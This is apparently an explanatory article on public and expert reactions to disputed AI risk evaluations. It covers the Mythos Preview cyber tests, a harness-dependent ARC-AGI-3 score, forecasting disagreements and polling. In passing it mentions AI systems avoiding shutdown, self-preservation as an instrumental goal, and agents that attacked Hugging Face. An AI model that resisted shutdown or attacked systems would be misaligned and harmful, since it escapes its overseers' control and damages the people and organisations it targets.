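# How the public responds to disputed AI risk evaluations

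## What a disputed AI risk evaluation is

An AI risk evaluation is a test, forecast or expert assessment of what an artificial intelligence system can do or what harm it could cause. In some evaluations, a tester gives a model a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. In others, forecasters or specialists estimate the probability of an outcome such as a major cyberattack or human extinction. An evaluation is disputed when people with relevant expertise publicly contest its method, meaning or source. Most of the people who then have to act on it, including elected officials, are laypeople who must judge a technical claim without the training to check it.

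### Who evaluates, and what the public gets to see

Developers test their own models and publish the results in documents called system cards. Governments also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. Independent groups include METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks a model can complete on its own; Epoch AI, which compiles and compares other people's results; and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests. An outside tester can examine an unreleased model only if the developer grants access.

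The public sees only a small part of all this. In June 2026 Epoch AI tried to gather every piece of public evidence on one model's hacking ability. The researchers were specialists with time to spend, but they had to read scores off AISI's published charts, according to the appendix to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). They left out one result because AISI had given no average for it, and they used figures from a security company's private test whose details they could not confirm. In the United States, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI companies were disclosing less as their models grew more powerful, and the federal government required no transparency from them.

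Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing an unrepaired software flaw makes it available to criminals. But it leaves outsiders with little evidence beyond the developer's word. *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), a post on the technology blog On my Om, makes this complaint about a model its developer named Mythos. It says that a mythos, in the oldest sense of the word, is "a story you receive rather than verify".

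### A dispute over measurement

Experts who dispute an AI risk evaluation may question the measurement, what the result implies, or the motives of whoever announced it. These objections require different kinds of evidence, but the public often hears them together.

A clear example of a measurement dispute arose in September 2026. On the day OpenAI began rolling out its model GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the scores as 62.7% and 99.9%. The model and the test were the same, but the foundation used a different harness for each score. A harness is the software that passes a model its task and manages what it keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure because it came from its Standard harness,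 which favours no company, while the higher score came from a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The Next Web, a technology news site, ran the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is one.) Both scores were counted correctly. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, but the 99.9% score may be better for judging what Astra can do with its maker's full support, which is arguably what someone worried about risk wants to know. Readers who see either score without any mention of the harness can't tell which of these purposes it suits.

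### The Mythos Preview episode

The other two disputes took place at the same time, in the spring of 2026. On 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. It published technical details for only some of the flaws that maintainers had already repaired. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that does not reveal the details but lets anyone confirm later that the company had them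 at the time.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* described a model that Anthropic "says is too dangerous to release to the general public". Anthropic's announcement was narrower, because the company planned to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. Some independent observers thought Anthropic was right to restrict the model, including the software developer Simon Willison in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026). Fortune reported that the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted urgent international cooperation in response.

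On a podcast that month, Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, called the release "fear-based marketing". According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, he likened Anthropic to someone who announces that he has built a bomb and then offers a shelter for $100 million to customers he chooses. Altman granted that some safety worries were legitimate and that very dangerous models would need other forms of release. His criticism was about why Anthropic was talking this way and who would end up controlling the technology.

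The charge had weaknesses. Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* noted that Altman had himself signed warnings about human extinction. The joke also reversed the direction of the money, since Anthropic was giving participants $100 million in usage credit, though it planned to charge them once the credit ran out. More importantly, a company can profit from a true warning, so whether Anthropic gained from the announcement doesn't affect what the model could do, even if it matters a good deal to how people decide whom to believe.

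Outside evidence on that question was available by 14 April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say for sure whether it could attack a well-defended system.

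Commentators accepted these numbers and drew opposite conclusions from them:

| Commentator | Reading of the AISI results |
| --- | --- |
| Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* | They back up Anthropic's claims |
| Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* | The jury is still out |
| Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* | A warning about the speed of AI development |

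This is a dispute over what a result implies. Willison was considering whether the ability was real, while Quinn was considering whether it threatened organisations with competent defences. The AISI tests are highly relevant to Willison's question but barely relevant to Quinn's. Computing's headline used the word "unprecedented", which does not appear in the institute's post.

More figures came out in May, but there was little more agreement. On 8 May METR added Mythos Preview to its chart of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled human would need. METR put Mythos Preview's at "at least 16 hours", with wide uncertainty, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

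Five days later AISI reported on a newer version. It completed the corporate simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI had estimated in November 2025 that such abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had now exceeded even the faster rate, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The same month Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, published an essay titled *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

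Epoch AI's review of 11 June resolved much of the dispute. The published scores came from two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and the one Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. People who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were often right about the early version. Models also scored so close to the maximum on several tests that those tests could no longer separate strong models from stronger ones.

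Epoch AI then assessed the claim separately for exploiting known flaws and finding new ones. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at exploiting known flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence was weaker for finding new flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic's credits had also paid for much more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anthropic's claim of a "leap" was therefore well supported for exploiting known flaws but unproven for finding new ones. Hardly any of the April coverage could have included this distinction.

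### How far apart experts are

The Mythos argument concerned one model over a few months. Experts disagree far more about the long run, and more evidence does not reliably reduce their disagreement.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI catastrophe and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding forecasting records. The concerned participants were all specialists recommended by staff at the project's funder and other members of the effective altruism movement. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse without recovery) by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%.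 After eight weeks the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort does not explain the disagreement. The two sides also had fairly similar expectations for the next few years. They searched for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their views most. One of the best they found was itself a risk evaluation: whether testers would conclude that an AI system could operate on its own and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would close about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or about 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

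The two groups disagreed over more general assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. They nearly agreed about the longer term, giving median probabilities of 30% and 40% for severe harm of several kinds within a thousand years. The 22 participants were hand-picked, so their answers cannot show how common either outlook is, but they do show that two well-informed groups can study the same material for weeks and still give estimates more than a hundredfold apart.

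A similar split appeared when Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI professionals ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Answers clustered around two pictures, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, and people who held the tool picture knew less of the safety literature. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that capable systems will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final aim. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term at all, which misstates the result.)

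Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was only −0.23, and it could arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. When Field gave participants a short text on the subject, their views barely changed. Only about a tenth of those invited took part.

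The largest recent exercise looks more alarming than either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method over three rounds, in which panel members gave ratings anonymously, saw the others' ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own. For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10%, assuming no additional measures against them. But harm counted as catastrophic if it reached one million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the Forecasting Research Institute's. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold nearer 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They also concede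 that specialists who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Panel members disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

Surveys of experts can also become disputed evaluations. In January 2024 the research group AI Impacts reported on a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, half of whom gave a probability of 5% or more that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Headlines reduced this to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, had declined to take part because some questions told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task would eventually exist. He also doubted that many respondents had analysed the risk carefully.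 Others pointed to the group's funding from effective altruist organisations, which have campaigned on extinction risk. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask researchers whether they take the risk seriously, and that she had written at length about the arguments against it.

### Concern, risk judgement and policy support

People arguing about public opinion on AI often conflate concern, risk judgement and policy support, which can change independently. Concern is how worried a person says they are. A risk judgement is their estimate of how likely or how large a harm is. Policy support is whether they favour a given measure against that harm.

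Even among experts, concern about an AI risk can differ from judgments about its severity, its probability and the right policy response. The panel that Saeri and colleagues consulted ranked overreliance on AI eighth among its top concerns but twentieth by severity. Part of that gap may arise because every member chose top concerns, while only those with relevant knowledge rated severity. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so some respondents must have agreed with both. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project argued that a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying call for the same policy response. A poll that finds widespread worry therefore does not show what probability people have in mind or which laws they want.

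*Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, summarises the classic account of why lay people judge risks differently from experts. It predates modern AI and followed a decade of studies on nuclear power, pesticides and other hazards. Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards for riskiness and for qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary and how well scientists understand the harm. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which ratings rose and fell together.

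In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League ranked them twenty-second. Expert rankings closely followed expected yearly deaths, but lay rankings did not. Ignorance of the death toll was not the main reason, because lay people who ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item also estimated that it caused the fewest deaths in an average year.

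Two clusters of qualities accounted for much of the difference. Slovic called the first dread, which covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, could be catastrophic, have fatal consequences, and spread risks and benefits unfairly. The second was unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, that people cannot observe, that science does not yet understand, or whose harm is delayed. Dread mattered most, and the more of it a hazard evoked, the more people wanted strict regulation. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg later objected that the method averages many people's ratings before comparing hazards, which makes the two clusters seem to explain more of any one person's views than they do.

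Applying this to AI is an inference, though a reasonable one. The harms that AI risk evaluations describe are new, hard to observe and potentially catastrophic. The people exposed to them also have little control. The Delphi panel rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments. If Slovic's pattern holds here, an expert who responds to worry about a model such as Mythos Preview by giving a lower probability of harm may change a listener's estimate without relieving much of the worry.

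## What opinion polls show about concern over AI

About half of American adults are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and that share has hardly changed since 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) put it at 52% in June 2026, compared with 9% who were more excited and 37% who felt both equally. Estimates of how many Americans fear that AI could end humanity vary much more. They ranged from a third to nearly three-quarters in the autumn of 2026, mostly because pollsters asked different questions and used different cutoffs for counting someone as fearful.

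### Three polls on human extinction

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the highest figure. The lowest came from a poll by the research firm Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post, which ABC described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A poll by the London firm Public First for Politico fell between the two. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gave that poll's sample and main results.

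| Poll | Date | Respondents | Subject of the question | Headline figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults nationwide | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |
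| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 US adults from a probability-based panel | Size of the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% saw a high risk |

Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about something that could "potentially" happen, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can truthfully say they are very concerned. Politico and ABC asked how large the risk was, but reported different parts of the scale. Politico's 63% combines the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. Another 15% saw a very small risk, 7% saw none and 15% didn't know, according to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*. ABC's 33% includes only people who called the risk high.

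Most of the difference between the headline figures disappears if we count only the stronger answers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned. In Politico's, 37% saw a significant risk or near-certainty, and the comparable figure in ABC's was 33%. These answers don't mean quite the same thing, so the match is partly luck. But it suggests that a little over a third of Americans take the possibility very seriously, while another quarter to a third have a milder worry that may or may not be counted in the headline figure. The polls also differed in their dates and in how they found respondents, so wording alone may not explain the differences in their results.

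Another problem is that respondents who call extinction "likely" may not be estimating its probability. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In an earlier YouGov survey, 44% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. Given that a quarter gave this answer about an alien invasion, many respondents probably meant only that they could imagine it happening. The 44% is better read as a ranking of AI against other threats than as an estimate of probability.

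In March 2026, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, according to a YouGov poll question that did not name AI.

### Good or bad for society

Wording and answer options also affect the milder question of whether AI does more harm than good. ABC found that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good, with almost nobody in between. When Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, 53% expected more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, only 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% said a positive one (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The other half were not sure or did not answer.

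Many respondents choose a middle position when a survey offers one. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July survey that asked 1,320 adults about AI's effect on the country over ten years. In it, 39% expected a negative effect, 18% expected a positive one, and 35% chose "equal". Depending on whether a poll offers a middle answer, headlines can therefore report that most Americans think AI is bad for society or that four in ten do, even when public opinion is much the same.

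When two pollsters ask nearly the same question, their results can agree closely. Annenberg found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 22% thought it had done about the right amount. When ABC asked a similar question three months later, two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough and 22% said it was doing about the right amount.

### Which harms worry people, and how much they matter

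Extinction was the least common of the five fears in ABC's poll. The most common was AI hacking into secure computer systems, which 73% called a high risk. The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview is about this ability. It was followed by the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%) and rising economic inequality (54%).

Worry about AI's effect on jobs has grown. Pew found that 71% of adults in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. In a Quinnipiac poll that made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

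Some poll results are more positive. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to help medical research and only 16% expected it to harm it. Americans are also less negative about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on the country. In ABC's poll, they split almost evenly, 50% to 49%, on whether AI is good or bad for them personally.

Very few voters treat AI as a leading political issue, even among those who think it is likely to cause extinction. In the poll that Jain describes, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and about 2% did both. So roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely named AI, hardly more than the share among all voters. These figures are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. According to Jain's headline, voters who think extinction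 likely "don't care", but they may instead think that politicians can do nothing about it, or may not firmly believe the answer they gave about extinction. The poll cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Local effects of AI seem to get more political attention. Data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, were a major factor for over half of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections, though not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most voters in that exit poll also saw AI doing more harm than good. The poll covered only people who voted, so that result is not a continuation of Quinnipiac's series on all adults.

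### How concern has moved since 2021

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare and that most surveys cover a single point in time. Pew Research Center has one of the few long series. The table shows the percentage of each group who were more concerned than excited about AI, combining Pew's totals with the age breakdown in its *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026).

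| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Overall concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 and has stayed within two points of that level since. Pew changed the question's wording after 2021, but the large rise came later. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Adults under 30 were the least concerned group in 2023, but by 2026 only people aged 65 and over were more concerned.

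Quinnipiac's series rose later. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March 2026, up 11 points in under a year. Pew's total rose by only two points between June 2025 and June 2026. The results can both be right because the questions differ. A person can be "more concerned than excited" in both years but change their mind about how AI will affect their daily life.

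The trend after March is less clear. Quinnipiac's figure was 53% in September, two points lower than in March and well within the margin of error. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share seeing a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question began in March. The September poll had a margin of error of three points. If August's was similar, the margin on the difference is about four points (3 × √2), so the rise could be chance. Neither series shows a surge in general pessimism during a summer and autumn full of alarming news.

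Concern about particular harms may still have risen. An Associated Press poll in September found that about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Annenberg found that opposition to building data centres locally rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July.

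Britons, like Americans, are worried about AI, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* (September 2026) reports that their worry is growing. Comparing levels of concern between countries is harder than comparing trends within one country. For Google, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries in autumn 2025. An online sample comes close to representing all adults in Germany but leaves out many people in India, and translated words such as "concerned" may differ in strength between languages.

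### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Polls about the pace of AI development look contradictory because they offer respondents different choices. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks and continuing it for the benefits, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many of the people who choose a pause over continuing would probably accept a slowdown if a pollster offered one.

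Other September polls fit this reading. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be a bad thing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, taken from 16 to 18 September, in which most wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely.

Poll results are harder to interpret when the questions mention competition with other countries. When Reuters/Ipsos asked which mattered more, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Yet most respondents to the CBS poll thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. People will rank two goals if a poll requires it, but many want both, and a politician could quote either poll to claim public support.

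Support for safety rules is very broad. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But most Americans already favour slower development, so this condition may make the rules more appealing to them. A question that mentioned higher prices or the loss of a service respondents use would be a tougher test of support.

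### The party split

In 2023, people on the right were, if anything, more worried about AI than people on the left. i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,440 adults that May, 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity, as did 70% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters and 60% of Joe Biden's. In Politico's September 2026 poll, the positions had almost exactly reversed, with 61% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats seeing at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity.

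Those two polls used different questions. YouGov's comparison over the same period is more useful because it tracks one concern, that AI will cause the end of humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest survey, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

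The gap between Democrats and Republicans varies with how strong an answer is counted. The YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September for the Economist found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points between the parties. In ABC's poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, a gap of 16 points. The gap was only nine points for Politico's "at least a moderate risk". In the Blaze's breakdown by 2024 vote, 17% of both left and right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Nearly all of the nine-point gap came from the next category, where 26% of the left and 17% of the right saw a significant risk.

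Other research has found little or no partisan division. Clearer Thinking, which studies reasoning and decision-making, found in data from October 2025 that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. Its full statistical model explained only 8% of the variation between people, so demographic details were a poor guide to how worried someone was. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded that AI was not a polarised issue, though the parties differed in how far they trusted scientists to look after the public's interests. CBS found in September 2026 that views did not closely follow party. Even in Annenberg's summer survey, fairly similar shares of Democrats (41%) and Republicans (36%) expected AI to have a negative effect on the country.

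Democrats and Republicans already differed on some questions about AI before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and before the September warnings and the argument in Washington about them. Those events may have widened the partisan gap but cannot have created it. Pew found no gap in June 2025, when 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to a Pew text reposted as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). From 2021 until then, Republicans had been the more concerned party. By March 2026 Democrats were more concerned, by 46% to 37%, on YouGov's question about technology ending the human race. In April 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable opinion of AI, while 53% of Republicans had a favourable one, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*.

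The parties disagree more about policy, but even there the division is limited. In ABC's poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In Politico's poll, 58% of respondents on the left and 44% on the right supported a pause, while 40% on the right preferred to continue.

### The public and the experts

The 5% in the headlines about the AI Impacts survey is a probability, while Politico's 63% is a share of people, so comparing them doesn't show that the public is far more frightened than experts. A researcher who believed in a 5% chance of extinction might tell Politico that the risk was moderate or significant, tell ABC that it was high, and tell Jain's pollster that extinction was not likely. Polling experts with these questions could easily produce the same spread of headlines as polling the public did.

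Answers also depend on the time period considered. Politico asked whether AI might destroy humanity one day, without setting a deadline. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project thought catastrophe very unlikely by 2100 but severe harm quite possible within a thousand years. They could have placed themselves near the bottom of Politico's scale or much higher, depending on the period they had in mind.

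One group of poll respondents, if taken literally, is much more pessimistic than the typical worried specialist. About 17% of Americans told Politico that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while the median initial estimate among the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned specialists was 25%. Some of the 17% may have been expressing dread or dislike of the industry more than estimating a probability.

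Working in technology does not reliably make people less concerned. In a YouGov poll, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. They were also more likely to say they were not concerned (51% against 45%), because fewer of them were undecided. Most of them are not AI specialists.

It is unclear whether familiarity with AI makes people more or less worried. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. The pattern was reversed in the older YouGov survey, where 37% of people who never used AI tools were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. Early users of AI may have been unusual people. Using AI may also make both its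 everyday benefits more obvious and its long-run power easier to believe in.

### Why a run of polls cannot show what caused a change

Most of these polls are cross-sections, meaning that the pollster interviews a new sample each time. Comparing two of them can show that the public's answers changed, if the change is larger than chance would produce, but not who changed their answers or why.

Trends within a group are hard to interpret partly because the group's membership changes. Someone who was 27 when Pew asked in 2021 was no longer in the 18–29 group in 2026, so the rise among young adults comes from comparing partly different groups of people. Membership of political groups changes too. If worried moderates began to call themselves liberals between 2023 and 2026, YouGov's figure for liberals could have risen without anyone becoming more worried.

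A panel, which interviews the same people again, avoids this. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people both in February–March and in June–July 2026. Panels also measure change more precisely. If A is a person's first answer and B is the second, then

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

People who are pessimistic in spring tend to be pessimistic in summer, so following the same individuals gives a more precise estimate of change than comparing the two full samples. For the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country, the estimated change was −2.4 points between the full samples (95% confidence interval −7.2 to +2.4) and −1.4 points among the same individuals (−5.1 to +2.3).

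Individual answers changed more than the average suggests. The correlation between people's spring and summer answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, so the spring answers accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the summer ones. Some people became more worried, others became less worried, and some probably just picked a neighbouring answer the second time.

Annenberg's two rounds of interviews happened to fall before and after the argument over Mythos Preview. The first ended on 20 March, before Anthropic announced the model, and the second began on 16 June, five days after Epoch AI's review. General pessimism about AI did not rise measurably between the rounds, and the margin of error makes an increase of more than two or three points unlikely. The survey could detect a shift in opinion, since it found that the same people's opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5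 points.

Even so, this does not prove that the Mythos dispute had no effect. It may have alarmed some people while something else reassured others, or most respondents may never have heard of it. The panel cannot explain the data centre result either. Birnbaum reports that opponents mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise, but people may have had the same objections in the spring.

September's polls are weaker evidence about causes, although many people will read them as showing the effect of that month's warnings. Politico, CBS, Reuters/Ipsos and the Economist all finished their interviews between 15 and 21 September, days after the head of Anthropic called for a slower pace and an Anthropic researcher resigned in alarm. A before-and-after comparison requires pollsters to have asked the same question shortly beforehand, as Reuters/Ipsos did in August. The three-point rise it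 found may be chance. If the rise was real, it could have come from the resignation, the calls for a slowdown, the summer's security incidents, an election campaign about data centres, or some combination of these.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown. Comparing their concern with that of people who hadn't would not show what effect the calls had, because people who were already worried had more reason to pay attention. To measure a warning's effect, researchers have to randomly assign who reads it.

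## How people form a judgement from conflicting estimates

Most people who hear two different figures for the same risk settle somewhere between them. Where they settle depends on what they believed beforehand, how much they trust each source and which figure they heard last. Nearly all measurements of this come from surveys about pollution and climate change, so applying them to AI is an inference.

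### A weighted average

A simple model treats a person's risk judgement as a weighted average of three numbers:

judged risk = (w0·p0 + w1·r1 + w2·r2) / (w0 + w1 + w2)

Here p0 is the probability the person had in mind before hearing any experts (their prior belief), r1 and r2 are the two experts' estimates, and each w is the weight the person gives to the number beside it. Under Bayesian updating, the standard rule for combining evidence, each weight would be the precision of its source (one divided by the variance of the estimate), so a vague source would count for less than an exact one. Laypeople rarely know how precise a source is, so their weights reflect trust, memory and how firmly they already held a view.

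In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the final median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% in the concerned group. Suppose someone with a prior of 5% hears both estimates. The weights below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for these figures.

| Weights (prior : low figure : high figure) | Judged risk |
| --- | --- |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 8.4% |
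| 1 : 1 : 2 | 11.3% |
| 1 : 2 : 1 | 6.3% |
| 2 : 1 : 1 | 7.5% |

Even with equal weights, the high figure has much more influence on the result, because an ordinary average of probabilities barely changes when a tiny risk is replaced by a small one. If the sceptics had said 1.2%, ten times their real figure, the equal-weights judgement would rise only from 8.4% to 8.7%. If the concerned group had said 10%, half their real figure, the judgement would fall from 8.4% to 5.0%.

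Someone who thinks in orders of magnitude would combine the figures differently. One way to model this is to convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), average the logarithms of the odds, and convert back. With equal weights, that gives 2.4% instead of 8.4%. Neither answer is simply a mistake, so when experts' figures differ more than a hundredfold, it is hard to say that a person has "overweighted" the worse one. This problem hardly arises in the surveys described below, where the higher figure was at most about twice the lower one.

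The model also assumes that both figures measure the same thing. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with different software set-ups, so the average of 81.3% doesn't describe its performance with either one. Similarly, Saeri and colleagues consulted a panel that defined catastrophe differently from the forecasting tournaments they cite. A lay audience that hears only the numbers will probably take such pairs for conflicting estimates and may try to average them.

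### Whether the higher figure counts for more

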